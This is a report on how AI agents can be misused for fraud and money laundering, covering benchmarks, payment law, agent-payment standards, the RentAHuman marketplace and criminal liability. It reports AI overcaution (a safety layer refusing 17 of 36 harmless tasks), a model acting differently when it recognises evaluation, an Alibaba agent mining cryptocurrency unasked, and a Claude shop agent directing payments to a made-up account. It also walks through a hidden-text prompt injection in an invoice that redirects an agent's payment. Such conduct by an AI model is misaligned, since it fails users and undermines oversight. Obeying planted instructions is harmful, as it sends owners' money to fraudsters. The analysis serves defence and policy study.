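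Stronger measures can also make an agent refuse harmless tasks. MirrorGuard, a system that checks each step and rewrites the agent's reasoning when it detects a risk, reduced the share of the same 50 tasks on which one small model acted harmfully from 100% to 24%. But it also refused 17 of 36 ordinary computer tasks. In Ma and colleagues' tests, GPT-5-mini refused 21 of the 60 harmless tasks when the researchers chose its tools. A version of Qwen3-235B, choosing its own tools, refused 74% of the harmful tasks and none of the harmless ones. This suggests that a model can be fairly cautious without turning away many honest users, though 60 harmless tasks are too few to prove a low error rate.

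The software around the model also affects how often an agent does harm. Feng and colleagues ran the same model, Kimi-K2, in two agent programs. It carried out harmful jobs 25% of the time in Claude Code and 71% of the time in OpenClaw, an open-source alternative. A business that builds an agent on someone else's model can therefore make the agent much more or less likely to carry out such jobs.

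### Criminals, money and honest users

None of these experiments involved a real criminal. GPT-4o divided the tasks in DecompBench, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the tasks that Ma and colleagues used. A fraudster with money at stake would learn from each refusal and try again. Pramod and colleagues acknowledge that a good score on their benchmark does not show how a monitor would perform against someone determined to evade it.

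The agents may also have behaved better because they recognised the test. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 can often tell an evaluation from real use, even when it doesn't say so, and that this awareness probably makes it modestly less willing to cooperate with misuse. On the other hand, benchmarks leave out the payment records, linked accounts and investigators that a company can use to detect misuse.

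No real money moved either. Most of the financial crimes in DecompBench are ones an insider would commit, such as altering a company's records. A money mule's transfer requires only an account number and an amount, not a false entry or a suspicious file.

These experiments differ most from ordinary use in their share of harmful tasks. Nearly all users of a real service are honest, but every task in DecompBench is harmful, as are 86% of those used by Ma and colleagues and about half of those that Pramod and colleagues took from the ICLR collection. The harmless tasks in these benchmarks also differ in content from the harmful ones, which gives a monitor something to detect. On a real service, an honest customer's courier booking can have exactly the same wording as a scammer's.

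## Agents that can pay and be deceived

The agents in those experiments handled simulated money, but some businesses and shoppers now let agents spend real money. The sums are probably still small. Only one in ten consumers would let an agent complete a purchase on its own, according to Mastercard's *The race for intent, consent & control*.

An agent with access to a payment account can help a fraudster in two ways. An outsider can trick it into handing over its owner's money, or the owner can use it to forward money stolen from somebody else. Companies and governments are developing refund rules, payment records and identity schemes for agents, which mostly address the first problem.

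### A false invoice

RUSI's hypothetical small business, whose agent pays invoices below £1,000, is a good test of the rules. Suppose the business owes a regular supplier £900. A fraudster posing as that supplier emails an invoice for the same amount, with hidden text that gives the agent new bank details. The agent has to read the invoice to know what to pay, and if this prompt injection works, it sends the £900 to the fraudster.

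The owner may not notice, because they set up the agent to avoid looking at invoices of this size. Even someone who opened the invoice might not see the hidden text. The bank statement shows a payment of the expected amount, so the first sign of trouble may be a reminder from the real supplier weeks later.

Fraudsters play the same trick on human bookkeepers, though a bookkeeper who notices the new details can ring the supplier. In *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*, the law firm Ashfords imagines an agent that pays every invoice matching an approved purchase order. That check would stop an invoice for goods nobody had ordered, but in RUSI's example the supplier, goods and amount could all match the order, and only the bank details would be wrong. It would be safer if the payment software accepted only account numbers on a list the owner had already confirmed,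 because text in an email couldn't change the list.

### Real mistakes

The shoe brand Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026. The larger retailer Next bought it, and Russell & Bromley's own website closed. Fraudsters then set up copycat shops to catch customers who were still searching for the brand. Some of these shops appeared in ChatGPT's answers to people looking for shoes or other goods, according to a June report by the scam-checking service Ask Silver, cited by RUSI.

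ChatGPT only recommended the shops, so customers still had to decide to pay. An agent with permission to buy might have made the purchase itself. The fraudsters also didn't need to give the chatbot hidden instructions if their shops looked genuine enough to appear in its searches.

Agents can misdirect money even when no fraudster is involved. In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office, and for a time the agent told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Employees also talked it into giving them discounts. Nobody committed a crime, but a fraudster could try to persuade such an agent to direct customers' payments to an account the fraudster controlled.

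Broader fraud statistics don't show how often this happens. In 2025–26, Report Fraud, the UK's national reporting agency, recorded a 370% increase in reports that identified AI as an enabler of the fraud. Those reports could involve a fake photograph or a well-written scam email rather than an agent that pays.

### Was the payment authorised?

British customers have two main ways to get money back after a fraudulent bank transfer. The first is the Payment Services Regulations 2017, which generally require the bank to refund an unauthorised payment promptly. A payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it, but the payer can consent in advance instead of approving each transaction. If a thief stole the owner's password and sent himself £900, the payment would clearly be unauthorised. In the invoice example, the owner knowingly let the agent pay invoices, so the bank can argue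 that the owner had consented.

The owner's reply depends on how much the permission covered. If the agent could pay only existing suppliers at verified bank details, the fraudster's account was outside the permission, and the owner has a decent argument that the payment was unauthorised. If the agent could choose recipients, the bank's argument is much stronger. RUSI points out that the rules don't make clear which kind of permission customers give when they set up an agent. Malcolm Dowden, an AI lawyer at Pinsent Masons, also thinks the core issue is whether an agent's payment exceeds the payer's authority. He mentions agents that do so because they hallucinate or go too far in pursuing a goal, whereas the agent in the invoice example does so because an outsider tells it to.

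The bank may be unable to tell these cases apart. It normally authenticates a customer with two independent proofs, such as a password and a code sent to a phone. Pinsent Masons argues that this system was designed for payments started by people and doesn't suit agents that make many transactions for a customer. The bank might know that the login was genuine but not what the customer had told the agent, and the customer would then have to produce those instructions.

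Some agents may work through a payment initiation service, a regulated firm that starts payments from a customer's bank account with the customer's explicit consent. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, says it is unclear who has "initiated" a payment when an agent acts autonomously. But it expects payment initiation services to remain responsible for what their systems do, so the agent's owner would at least have a regulated firm to complain to.

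### When the fraudster deceives software

The second route covers authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a fraudster tricks customers into sending the money themselves. Since October 2024, banks have generally had to reimburse victims for transfers within the UK. The scheme protects consumers, charities and businesses with fewer than ten staff, so the business in the example would qualify.

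The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, up to £85,000, according to the law firm Freshfields (2026). If the business got its £900 back in full, each bank would pay £450. The sending bank may also deduct up to £100 from a claim, which can be a large share of the loss when an agent handles only small invoices. The account the fraudster uses often belongs to a money mule, so the equal split gives the mule's bank a financial reason to look for mules among its customers.

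The difficulty is the definition of an APP scam, which requires the fraudster to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer" into sending money to somebody they didn't intend to pay. In the example, the fraudster manipulated the agent, and the owner never saw the invoice. The owner could reply that a business can only be deceived through whoever acts for it, and that the agent has taken the bookkeeper's place. That argument seems reasonable, but it's unclear under the rules how the definition applies to software.

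Banks can also refuse a claim if the customer was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a specific warning about the payment. If an agent clicks past such a warning, it is unclear whether the owner has ignored it, since the owner may not know the warning existed.

RUSI therefore places the payment in a grey area between the two routes, because it is too authorised for the first and not human-led enough for the second. An ombudsman might well find it unfair for a bank to refuse both claims, since the bank would have to treat the agent's decision as the owner's own when judging consent but not when judging deception.

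Requiring banks to refund every such payment would also have drawbacks. Freshfields warns that banks' total exposure could be significant because agents can authorise payments so quickly and on such a scale. It suggests that banks consider sharing the risk with agent developers by contract. Otherwise developers might pay nothing towards the refunds, even though they are best able to make agents resist prompt injection.

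In its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), HM Treasury acknowledges that the 2017 regulations predate AI agents and asks whether the provisions on authentication, consent and liability need updating. The consultation closed on 6 October, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Modernising Payment Services Regulation HM Treasury Consultation* (2026), so any new rules are still some way off.

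HM Treasury also describes a recent change that lets banks delay a payment by up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect APP fraud and need more time to contact the customer. This could give an agent's owner the kind of pause that Josh, the Home Office interviewee, had at the post office. But an expected £900 payment might not look suspicious enough to trigger a delay.

Card payments fall outside the APP scheme, but card companies have begun to offer their own protections. An executive told American Banker, in *Amex tries to 'grease the skids' for agentic commerce*, that American Express will cover errors involving the AI agent in purchases made with the company's tools. Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, suggested that Visa would offer similar protections, according to Payments Dive. It isn't clear that an agent deceived by a fraudster has made an "error". The protections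 are also meant for the agent's user, so they wouldn't help a stranger whose stolen money the agent had forwarded.

### Records of what the user authorised

Many of these disputes would be easier to settle with a reliable record of the user's instructions. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) sets out technical rules for creating one. Companies including Mastercard, PayPal and American Express contributed to it.

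Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains that AP2 uses two main documents. An Intent Mandate records the user's instructions to the agent, such as a price limit, a preferred merchant and whether the purchase must be refundable. A Cart Mandate confirms the specific purchase. The user can approve the purchase directly, or the agent can go ahead within the limits already set. Both mandates are cryptographically signed, so others can check that the holder of a particular digital key signed them and that nobody has altered them since.

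Suppose a shopper asks for running shoes costing no more than £80, and the agent buys a pair for £120. The two mandates won't match, so the shopper can show that the agent exceeded its instructions.

In the invoice example, much would depend on how precisely the owner had written the mandate. If it listed the suppliers' account numbers, the payment to the fraudster would fall outside it, and software could block the transfer. If the mandate only authorised the agent to pay invoices below £1,000, the fraudulent payment would comply with it, and the record would then help the bank to argue that the owner had consented.

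AP2's designers want "non-repudiable proof of intent from all parties", or proof that the parties can't later deny. They present it mainly as a safeguard against agents that hallucinate or misread instructions. "Intent" here means what the user asked the agent to do, not why they wanted it done. Claire, the mule from the Home Office study, could have signed an accurate mandate for each transfer. The mandate would have proved that she wanted the money sent, but not where it came from or what the man on the phone had told her.

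The same limit applies to the courier in Ohio. A signed booking would prove that somebody with access to the account wanted a package collected. It might help investigators, since the user couldn't easily blame the agent for inventing the errand. But if a criminal had recruited someone else to open the account, the signature would be that person's.

### Knowing the agent

Payment companies also want to know which agent they are dealing with. Visa and Mastercard have released products for managing the risks of agents and are working on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol with Ant International, a payments company, according to *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026). The name comes from "know your customer", the banks' term for identity checks. Mastercard is also working with Google and the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for secure sign-in standards, on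 common frameworks for transactions that the user has consented to.

EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for payment cards, has set up a task force on agents. Digital Transactions (2026) reports that EMVCo's future standards may include Know Your Agent and "Agentic Transaction Indicators", which would presumably mark payments made by agents. The identity company World has also launched a scheme with the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase that identifies "human-backed agents", according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*.

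Such checks should make it harder for an impostor to pass as a trusted agent. They do much less to stop a dishonest user from misusing a legitimate agent, since a merchant could identify the agent and the company behind it without learning what a purchase was for.

A marker on agents' payments might be more useful for detecting money laundering. Money leaving a person's account soon after it arrives is a warning sign, but an agent that pays bills automatically might move money this way every day. If banks could recognise agents' payments, they could work out what is normal for agents and look for departures from it. Two industry leaders said at a conference covered by Pape (2026), in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, that banks' fraud and identity controls weren't built for software that acts as the customer.

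The task may soon become harder. Mastercard is preparing a service called Agent Pay for Machines, which would let agents buy from and sell to each other. Mastercard's chief product officer, Jorn Lambert, expects very high volumes of very small, very fast payments, according to American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* A bank that monitored each payment separately would have little evidence to judge it by, as with Linda's small translation fees.

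### The six banks' principles

In September 2026, six large banks published principles for shopping by AI agents. The group includes Bank of America and Capital One (Pizzolato, 2026, *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?*). The banks warned of new fraud, privacy and payment risks (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks*). They were particularly concerned that agents could expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*).

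The banks' most relevant proposal is an auditable record of each transaction. According to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026), the record would show what the customer asked the agent to do, what authority the customer gave it, and what happened before and after the payment.

The events before the payment could matter most. If the record included the documents the agent had read, an investigator could find the hidden text in the false invoice and see why the bank details had changed. In a mule's case, the record might include a recruiter's message that the mule had pasted into the request, much like the screenshots that bank staff found so useful in the Home Office study. But such a complete record would also give banks and merchants a lot of private information about honest customers, and privacy is one of the banks' own concerns.

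Several banks have restricted outside agents. By mid-October, four of the largest US banks were turning away agents that customers had given their logins. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that outside agents could see customers' accounts but couldn't move money on their own. Later that month, Royal Bank of Canada blocked third-party personal agents from its online banking, according to PYMNTS's *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks* (2026). In November, JPMorgan began blocking agents from shopping with credit cards that customers had given them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had warned in October about "rogue agents" and told customers to understand the risk that liability might pass to them.

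Such a block should stop an outside agent from paying a fraudster or forwarding a fraudster's money, provided the bank can recognise the agent. The banks may also have commercial motives. Pizzolato notes that they called for standards while technology and payment companies were already pressing ahead. A bank that shuts out other companies' agents may also keep more customers in its own app. Still, the uncertainty about refunds gives banks a good reason to be cautious.

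### What regulators have said

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates payment firms, has become more willing to write rules for agents. Its *Regulatory Priorities* (2026), published in March, lists preparing for the future of payments as a priority and commits the FCA to considering whether payments by agents require new or different regulation. Payment Expert (2026) saw this as a notable step beyond the FCA's usual policy of applying existing rules to new technology.

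By October the FCA was planning a framework for finance carried out by agents that would cover their identity, the authority customers delegate to them, accountability, and how they make transactions (PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance*, 2026). Sheldon Mills, who led a review of AI in retail finance for the FCA, expects people to delegate more and more to AI applications (PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance*).

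*Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, discusses whether a central body should make agent identity compulsory. It compares this with how private firms must check their customers under official principles. It also points out that payment systems are supposed to produce the same result from the same input, and that fraud controls and legal certainty rely on this. But an agent might pay one invoice and later query an identical one.

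Most of this work aims to protect the agent's owner. International bodies concerned with financial crime have instead considered agents as tools for criminals, notably in FATF's warning about mule accounts run by agents. RUSI cites an older, more general warning from Europol that AI can create synthetic identities and make scams more convincing and easier to scale. FinCEN's 2024 alert on deepfakes covered fake identity documents and videos that criminals use to get past banks' checks, not agents that make payments.

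### Could an agent forward stolen money?

An agent could forward stolen money through a cryptocurrency wallet, without a bank account. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes how developers already give agents wallets. One agent, Terminal of Truths, received a wallet containing a token called GOAT and promoted the token, and its holding rose above $1 million.

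Marino and Juels argue that cryptocurrency wallets make harmful payments unusually hard to stop. Opening one requires only a pair of cryptographic keys, not an identity check. A bank can often freeze an account or reverse a mistaken transfer, but on a blockchain no central institution can do either. Transactions are public, but they are linked to addresses instead of names. If an agent forwarded a fraud victim's money from its wallet, the victim might be able to trace the payment but not recover it.

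Their argument is a little too strong for stablecoins, tokens designed to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. The companies that issue the largest stablecoins can freeze tokens at particular addresses and have done so. Marino and Juels also acknowledge that governments can exert some control at the exchanges where people turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money. HM Treasury intends to bring certain stablecoins under its payment rules, which would give British regulators more say over the firms that handle them.

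Both FATF and Marino and Juels describe what agents could do, not a known case of someone using an ordinary agent as a money mule. The evidence that people can deceive agents is much stronger than the evidence that criminals already use them to forward stolen money. A successful case might also be hard to recognise, because the bank or exchange would see only a payment from a customer's account, and the AI company would see only a user asking for one.

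## RentAHuman and agents that hire people

An AI agent that can spend money can also hire people. RentAHuman, a website launched in early February 2026 by the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani, lets AI agents post paid errands for people to do. The agent then acts as an intermediary between its user and a worker, and the worker may be the one who doesn't know what the errand is for.

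### How a task is posted, accepted and paid for

The site works much like an ordinary freelance marketplace. The poster describes the task, the place and the proof they want, such as a photograph, then picks someone from the people who apply. The worker does the job and sends the proof. The payment stays in escrow until the poster approves the work, according to RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task*. Posters can also search profiles and message people directly.

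An agent can hire people without its user's involvement, as Dallas Innovates' *‘RentAHuman’ Platform Includes North Texans Who Can Be Rented by AI Agents* explains. The agent connects to the platform through an API, an interface that lets one program use another without a browser, or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving AI models tools.

Early tasks on RentAHuman included checking whether a shop address existed and watering a tree, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a commentary by an Iranian lawyer who signed up. The site also suggests sending someone to "collect a package". A worker who accepted that task would know roughly as much about it as Hall, the Uber driver killed in Ohio, knew about her own task.

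### What people posted

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) analysed the 303 tasks publicly visible on the site on 20 February. Two coders separately labelled each task as relevant to security or not, then sorted the relevant ones into six classes of abuse. They disagreed on 24 tasks at first, discussed these, and counted a task as harmless if they still couldn't agree.

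To measure agreement they used Cohen's kappa, which allows for the matches two people would get by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of labels that matched and pₑ is the share expected to match by chance. Mehta and Deshkumar report a κ of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement, but this looks too high. With 24 disagreements, pₒ is 0.92. If each coder marked about 17% of the tasks as relevant, pₑ is about 0.72, which makes κ about 0.72. This is still decent agreement, but the coders evidently found some tasks hard to judge.

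| Class of abuse | Tasks | Example | Median pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | Opening email accounts for somebody else | $13 |
| Standing in for another person | 4 | Attending job interviews under someone else's profile | $60 an hour |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | Phoning a public library to confirm its opening hours | $10 |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | Following an account | $1 |
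| Getting around login checks | 1 | Helping with a one-time passcode | $60 |
| Referral fraud | 5 | Joining a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link | $4 |

One of the account-fraud tasks offered $150 in cryptocurrency for each verified account on a financial platform. Mehta and Deshkumar call this textbook recruitment of money mules. Thirty-five people applied, but it is unclear from that number how many understood the offer.

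The widely quoted price of $25 is the median payment per worker across all the tasks, including harmless ones and excluding two joke offers of about a million dollars. Most of the abusive tasks paid less.

Some of the tasks in the table may have been innocent. Seven of the twelve reconnaissance tasks were calls to the library. The coders also marked as relevant a request to meet a man at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. This could have been a test of who would turn up, or somebody could have just wanted a drink. The worker couldn't have told which from the wording and would have had no other information.

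### Did agents post the tasks?

Each poster's identifier shows how they connected to the site. People or programs using a browser posted 204 tasks, while 52 came through the API and 47 through MCP. The last two, both "programmatic" channels, account for 99 tasks, or 32.7% of the total.

Use of a programmatic channel doesn't prove that an agent acted on its own. A person can write a task and send it through the API, and someone may approve every post that an MCP-connected agent makes. Agents can also be mistaken for people, because an agent that operates a browser looks like a human visitor. Mehta and Deshkumar describe 32.7% as a lower bound, which is fair for posts made through software, but the share that agents decided to post could be higher or lower.

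They therefore looked for other signs of automation. One account, which used the name "Claude" among others, posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds. Some tasks asked workers to send their results to a web address that pointed back to the workers' own computers, a mistake that a person checking the text would probably have caught. These are good signs that software posted the tasks, but an ordinary script without AI could have done the same, and anyone can call an account "Claude".

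The study contains direct evidence that people used the site's tools to automate abuse. Its evidence that agents hired people in ways their users hadn't intended is only suggestive, and Mehta and Deshkumar found no case in which prompt injection made an agent hire someone.

Workers had even less information than the researchers about who had posted a task. In the site's data, the poster was listed as "human" for 300 of the 303 tasks, including all 99 that came through programmatic channels.

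### Would simple screening have caught the abuse?

Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven screening rules and applied them to the same 303 tasks. Some rules matched phrases about opening accounts or sharing passwords, and another matched requests to continue the conversation on an outside messaging service. The rules flagged 52 tasks (17.2%). The coders had labelled 51 of these as abuse, and the other was a false alarm. However, the six classes in the table add up to only 35 tasks, and Mehta and Deshkumar don't explain the difference.

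The result is less impressive than it sounds, because they wrote the rules after labelling the tasks and had no new tasks to test them on. They also re-examined two borderline tasks that the rules had flagged and counted both as abuse. The test does show that much of the abuse was crude enough for a keyword search to find. Nobody at RentAHuman seems to have been looking, since a request for 100 accounts with shared passwords stayed up for its full run.

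One rule, which picked out tasks with many openings at low pay, produced 35 of the flags. It might work less well today because RentAHuman now advertises data collection and design comparisons, and honest customers for those services may well want to hire many people for small sums.

None of the rules would have had much reason to flag a request to collect a package.

### How much work was done?

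Many people applied for tasks on the site, but few places were filled. The median task drew 29 applications, and one drew 7,815. The 303 tasks had places for 12,049 workers, and posters had filled 0.8% of them by one of Mehta and Deshkumar's counts and about 2.4% by another. Of the 37 tasks marked as completed, 35 had no places filled.

Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that some posters got work done without paying for it. One of them applied for a task, followed an Instagram page as requested and sent a screenshot, but was never accepted or paid. One attempt isn't enough to show that this was common. Posters may also have closed tasks that they had abandoned or created as tests.

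Journalists had similar experiences. The reporter for Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) "didn't make a single cent", according to the article's full title. By Futurism's account, Reece Rogers of Wired found that most of the jobs offered were scams to promote AI start-ups.

Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells AI tools, summarises an investigation of RentAHuman that the journalist Eva Wolfangel reportedly carried out for the German newspaper Die Zeit. One of her sources, the researcher Christopher Helm, had downloaded the site's internal data, which was open to anyone. Every profile showed zero under "Total Bookings", and more than 400,000 of the 500,000 profiles were duplicates. Three people had said publicly that a bot called Memeothy hired them, but they told Wolfangel that they had approached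 the bot themselves, and the deals had taken place on X. The blog post also mentions somebody on the site who offered $200 per bank account for money laundering.

This account is second-hand, and Artificial Studio uses it to advertise its own products. *The Meatspace Worker*, from a second blog, extrasmall0, attributes to Die Zeit the narrower finding that no AI agent had yet assigned a task to a human. That would not rule out people hiring other people.

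The claim about duplicates is plausible. PointGuard AI's *RentAHuman Agentic Marketplace Leak Exposes 187K User Emails* also describes an unprotected database, containing 187,714 email addresses. That is far fewer than the number of profiles, although the database may not have held every user's address.

Zero bookings is harder to reconcile with the 39 tasks marked as assigned in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample. Bookings and advertised tasks are separate functions on the site, so the column Helm saw may have left out people hired through advertisements. Wilkins, in *Man Lets AI Rent His Body*, also quotes someone who complained of "incessant messages from an AI employer". There was probably some paid work in those first weeks, but very little, and it is unclear whether agents commissioned any of it.

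RentAHuman was apparently still running in October 2026, when iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026) described it as a place where agents find people for short tasks. Wilkins reports in *New Site Lets AI Rent Human Bodies* that Liteplo claimed just over 130 people at launch. The site reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks and more than 776,000 by July. Its home page advertises over 787,000 profiles, so growth seems to have nearly stopped. The page doesn't give the number of completed jobs.

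The dating studio that Anthropic banned is a better-documented case of gig workers helping with a fraud that was run largely by AI, although the studio recruited those workers itself.

### When software does the recruiting

The recruiters in the Home Office study spent a lot of time on their mules, sometimes ringing them every day. An agent could write to hundreds of people at once and answer their questions at any hour. This would save the recruiter's time, but the criminal would still have to pay the workers, and paying a hundred people $12 each to open accounts would cost $1,200.

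Cheap labour was also available for online abuse long before AI agents existed. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research which found that about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary freelance site, involved abuse such as creating accounts in bulk. Mehta and Deshkumar found a lower share on RentAHuman. RentAHuman adds a way for software to hire people for errands in the physical world, although 91.7% of the tasks in their sample could be done remotely.

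Scale matters most when an agent divides one job among many people. JURIST describes a hypothetical user who tells an agent to find out everything about a person's daily routine. The agent hires several strangers, each of whom reports one ordinary observation, and only the agent and its user see the combined reports. Whether or not the workers are legally guilty, none of them could have recognised the stalking from a single errand. The agent received the full instruction and could have recognised it, so refusing at that point would protect both the target and the workers.

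If the user has also lied to the agent, that safeguard disappears. A worker who asks the agent what the errand is for will get the user's cover story, because the agent has no better information. A human recruiter who knows the truth might hesitate or contradict himself, as Josh's contact did when he dodged questions about the missing stock.

When an agent does the hiring, there is also no human recruiter whom police can arrest and question about who he works for. Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* notes in its summary of Krook's paper that an agent can't be punished, and that its user can clone it or restart it under a new account faster than the authorities can act. But somebody still has to fund the agent. According to JURIST, RentAHuman settles payments through ordinary cards and bank transfers, which usually leave a record of the payer.

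RentAHuman can also see more than any worker can. The account that called itself "Claude" posted under three names but kept the same identifier throughout, so the company could have read all 20 of the account's tasks together. The company can evidently check its users when it wants to, since it told the Iranian lawyer when he registered that paid tasks weren't available in his country.

The worker still needs a believable reason to say yes. Most of the requests in the Home Office survey came from someone the mule knew, whereas an agent on a website is a stranger, more like the fake employers who recruited Linda and Josh. A marketplace can make a stranger seem more credible, though, and Mehta and Deshkumar found the site's "certified" badge on several problematic tasks. RentAHuman may also make odd requests easier to accept, because someone who has seen advertisements for watering trees has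 less reason to question an AI agent's request for a photograph of a doorway.

Workers also have to believe they will be paid. Some mules in the Home Office study lost trust in the scheme when the money didn't come. On RentAHuman, a criminal would be recruiting people who had already applied for many jobs and earned nothing. They might be desperate enough to take any job, or they might have stopped checking the site.

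## Criminal responsibility when the intermediary does not know

A worker who collects a package for an AI agent may help with a fraud without committing a crime. Most serious offences require both a criminal act and a guilty mind, and a worker who believes the agent's cover story doesn't have a guilty mind. English judges were already dealing with unwitting helpers in the sixteenth century.

### The innocent agent rule

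In *Saunders and Archer*, a case from the 1570s, a husband named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. She knew nothing of the poison, and no court convicted her. As Krook recounts, the court convicted Saunders of murdering the child. The mother was an innocent agent, a person who performs the criminal act without a guilty mind. Whoever uses an innocent agent counts as the offender.

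When a planner uses a helper who commits no crime because they don't know about the scheme, courts treat the planner as having performed the act himself, with the helper as his instrument. Without this rule, a planner could escape liability by choosing ignorant helpers, because an accomplice is normally guilty of helping with someone else's crime, and here the helper has committed none. Similarly, under a US federal statute, anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves is punishable as if they had done it. The statute does not expressly require a human to perform the act.

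Some unwitting helpers haven't performed a criminal act, so they don't need to rely on their ignorance. Krook imagines an agent that plans a terrorist attack and hires one person to buy a backpack, another to rent storage space and another to buy tickets to a match. Each errand is legal. A money mule is in a weaker position because laundering law forbids moving criminal money, so the mule's guilt depends on what they knew or suspected.

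### Knowledge, suspicion and looking away

British and American law set different thresholds for the main laundering offences:

| State of mind | What the person thought | Enough in the UK? | Enough in the US? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The money comes from crime | Yes | Yes |
| Wilful blindness | It very probably does, so I'll avoid finding out | Yes, as suspicion | Yes, as knowledge |
| Recklessness | There is a serious risk that it does, but I'll go ahead | Usually, as suspicion | No |
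| Suspicion | There is a real possibility that it does | Yes | No |
| Negligence | Nothing, though a careful person would have noticed | No | No |

Under Britain's Proceeds of Crime Act, a person who handles criminal money can be guilty of laundering if they know or suspect that it comes from crime. Staff at banks and other regulated firms can commit a separate offence by failing to report money they had reasonable grounds to suspect. The main US statute requires the person to know that the money came from some kind of serious crime, though not which kind. Prosecutors must usually also prove something more, such as that the person knew the transaction was meant to disguise the money's origin. A second US offence, for transactions above $10,000, does not require this additional proof, but the person must still know that the money came from crime.

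Claire, the Home Office interviewee, kept £2,000 from each payment she forwarded. If she had thought the money might well be stolen, a British jury could have convicted her. An American jury would have needed proof that she knew, or that she was wilfully blind. In either country, her generous fee would be evidence of what she thought, but not conclusive evidence.

The US Supreme Court set out the modern test for wilful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent dispute about deep fryers. A company had copied a competitor's fryer and then asked a lawyer whether its design infringed any patents, without telling him about the copying. The Court held that a person is wilfully blind only if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. It took the idea from criminal law and said that recklessness was not enough.

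A user could treat an AI agent the way the company treated its lawyer. Someone who strongly suspects that incoming payments are stolen, and sets up an agent to forward them so as not to see the details, has probably met both parts of the test. A business owner who automates small invoices to save time has not. Krook thinks workers who take a "don't ask questions" approach may also be guilty through wilful ignorance.

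The law is less clear if the agent's written reasoning identifies a payment as a probable scam but the user never reads that reasoning. Courts often treat a human employee's knowledge as the employer's, at least in civil cases. But software isn't an employee or a legal person, and no settled rule treats its output as something its user knew.

### Krook's responsibility gap

Krook argues that AI agents create a "responsibility gap", a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for harm done by learning machines that their manufacturers can't predict or control. Krook's introduction sets out three scenarios.

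In the first, a user gives an agent a lawful goal and the agent commits a crime to achieve it. The user tells the agent to "make me lots of money", and is horrified when it creates a pyramid scheme and hires people through the freelance site Fiverr to set up the company and run meetings. Krook concludes that neither the user nor the developer intended the crime, that the agent can't be guilty of anything, and that the workers may not have known about it. He mentions a real agent at the Chinese company Alibaba that began mining cryptocurrency during training without being asked.

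In the second scenario, nobody can identify the user, who has hidden behind a shell company or software that disguises their location. Without the user's instructions, it is also hard to tell whether the agent followed them or went wrong. The hired worker may be the only person the police can find. Krook warns that the police would then have a strong incentive to find a way to hold the worker responsible. Money mules are already in much the same position.

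In the third, a user directs a team of agents that create further agents and hire people. The agents may come from several companies, and each branch may have information about only its own part. Krook thinks a developer could rarely foresee what such a network would do. A user who set it up to commit a crime would be liable, but one who merely started a long chain of events might not be.

He later adds a user who openly orders a crime and a group of users acting together. With four parties (user, agent, developer and worker) in each of the five scenarios, he counts 20 possible results. The party is clearly liable in one, liable depending on knowledge, intent or negligence in ten, and not liable in nine. This count makes the gap in the law look larger than it is, because the agent itself accounts for five of the nine, and a crime can still be punished when one of the four parties is innocent.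 Only the first scenario, where everyone might be innocent, has a real gap. In the second, the anonymous user may well be guilty but is hard to find.

### His proposed reforms

Krook would make users and workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, so prosecutors wouldn't have to prove a guilty mind. He draws partly on Britain's Animals Act 1971, which makes the keeper of an animal known to be dangerous liable for harm it does, even if the keeper is not at fault. He also proposes an offence of knowingly bypassing an AI model's safeguards, though he acknowledges that it could apply to legitimate researchers.

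Strict liability seems reasonable for someone who releases an agent they know to be dangerous. It would be much harsher on workers, who would lose the protection of the innocent agent rule. Krook suggests that a worker should look into a suspicious request, such as one to accept a huge money transfer. But "common knowledge" is a poor guide to what workers can recognise. Most people in the Home Office polls failed to recognise muling even from a description, and neither Linda's small payments nor Hall's delivery looked suspicious.

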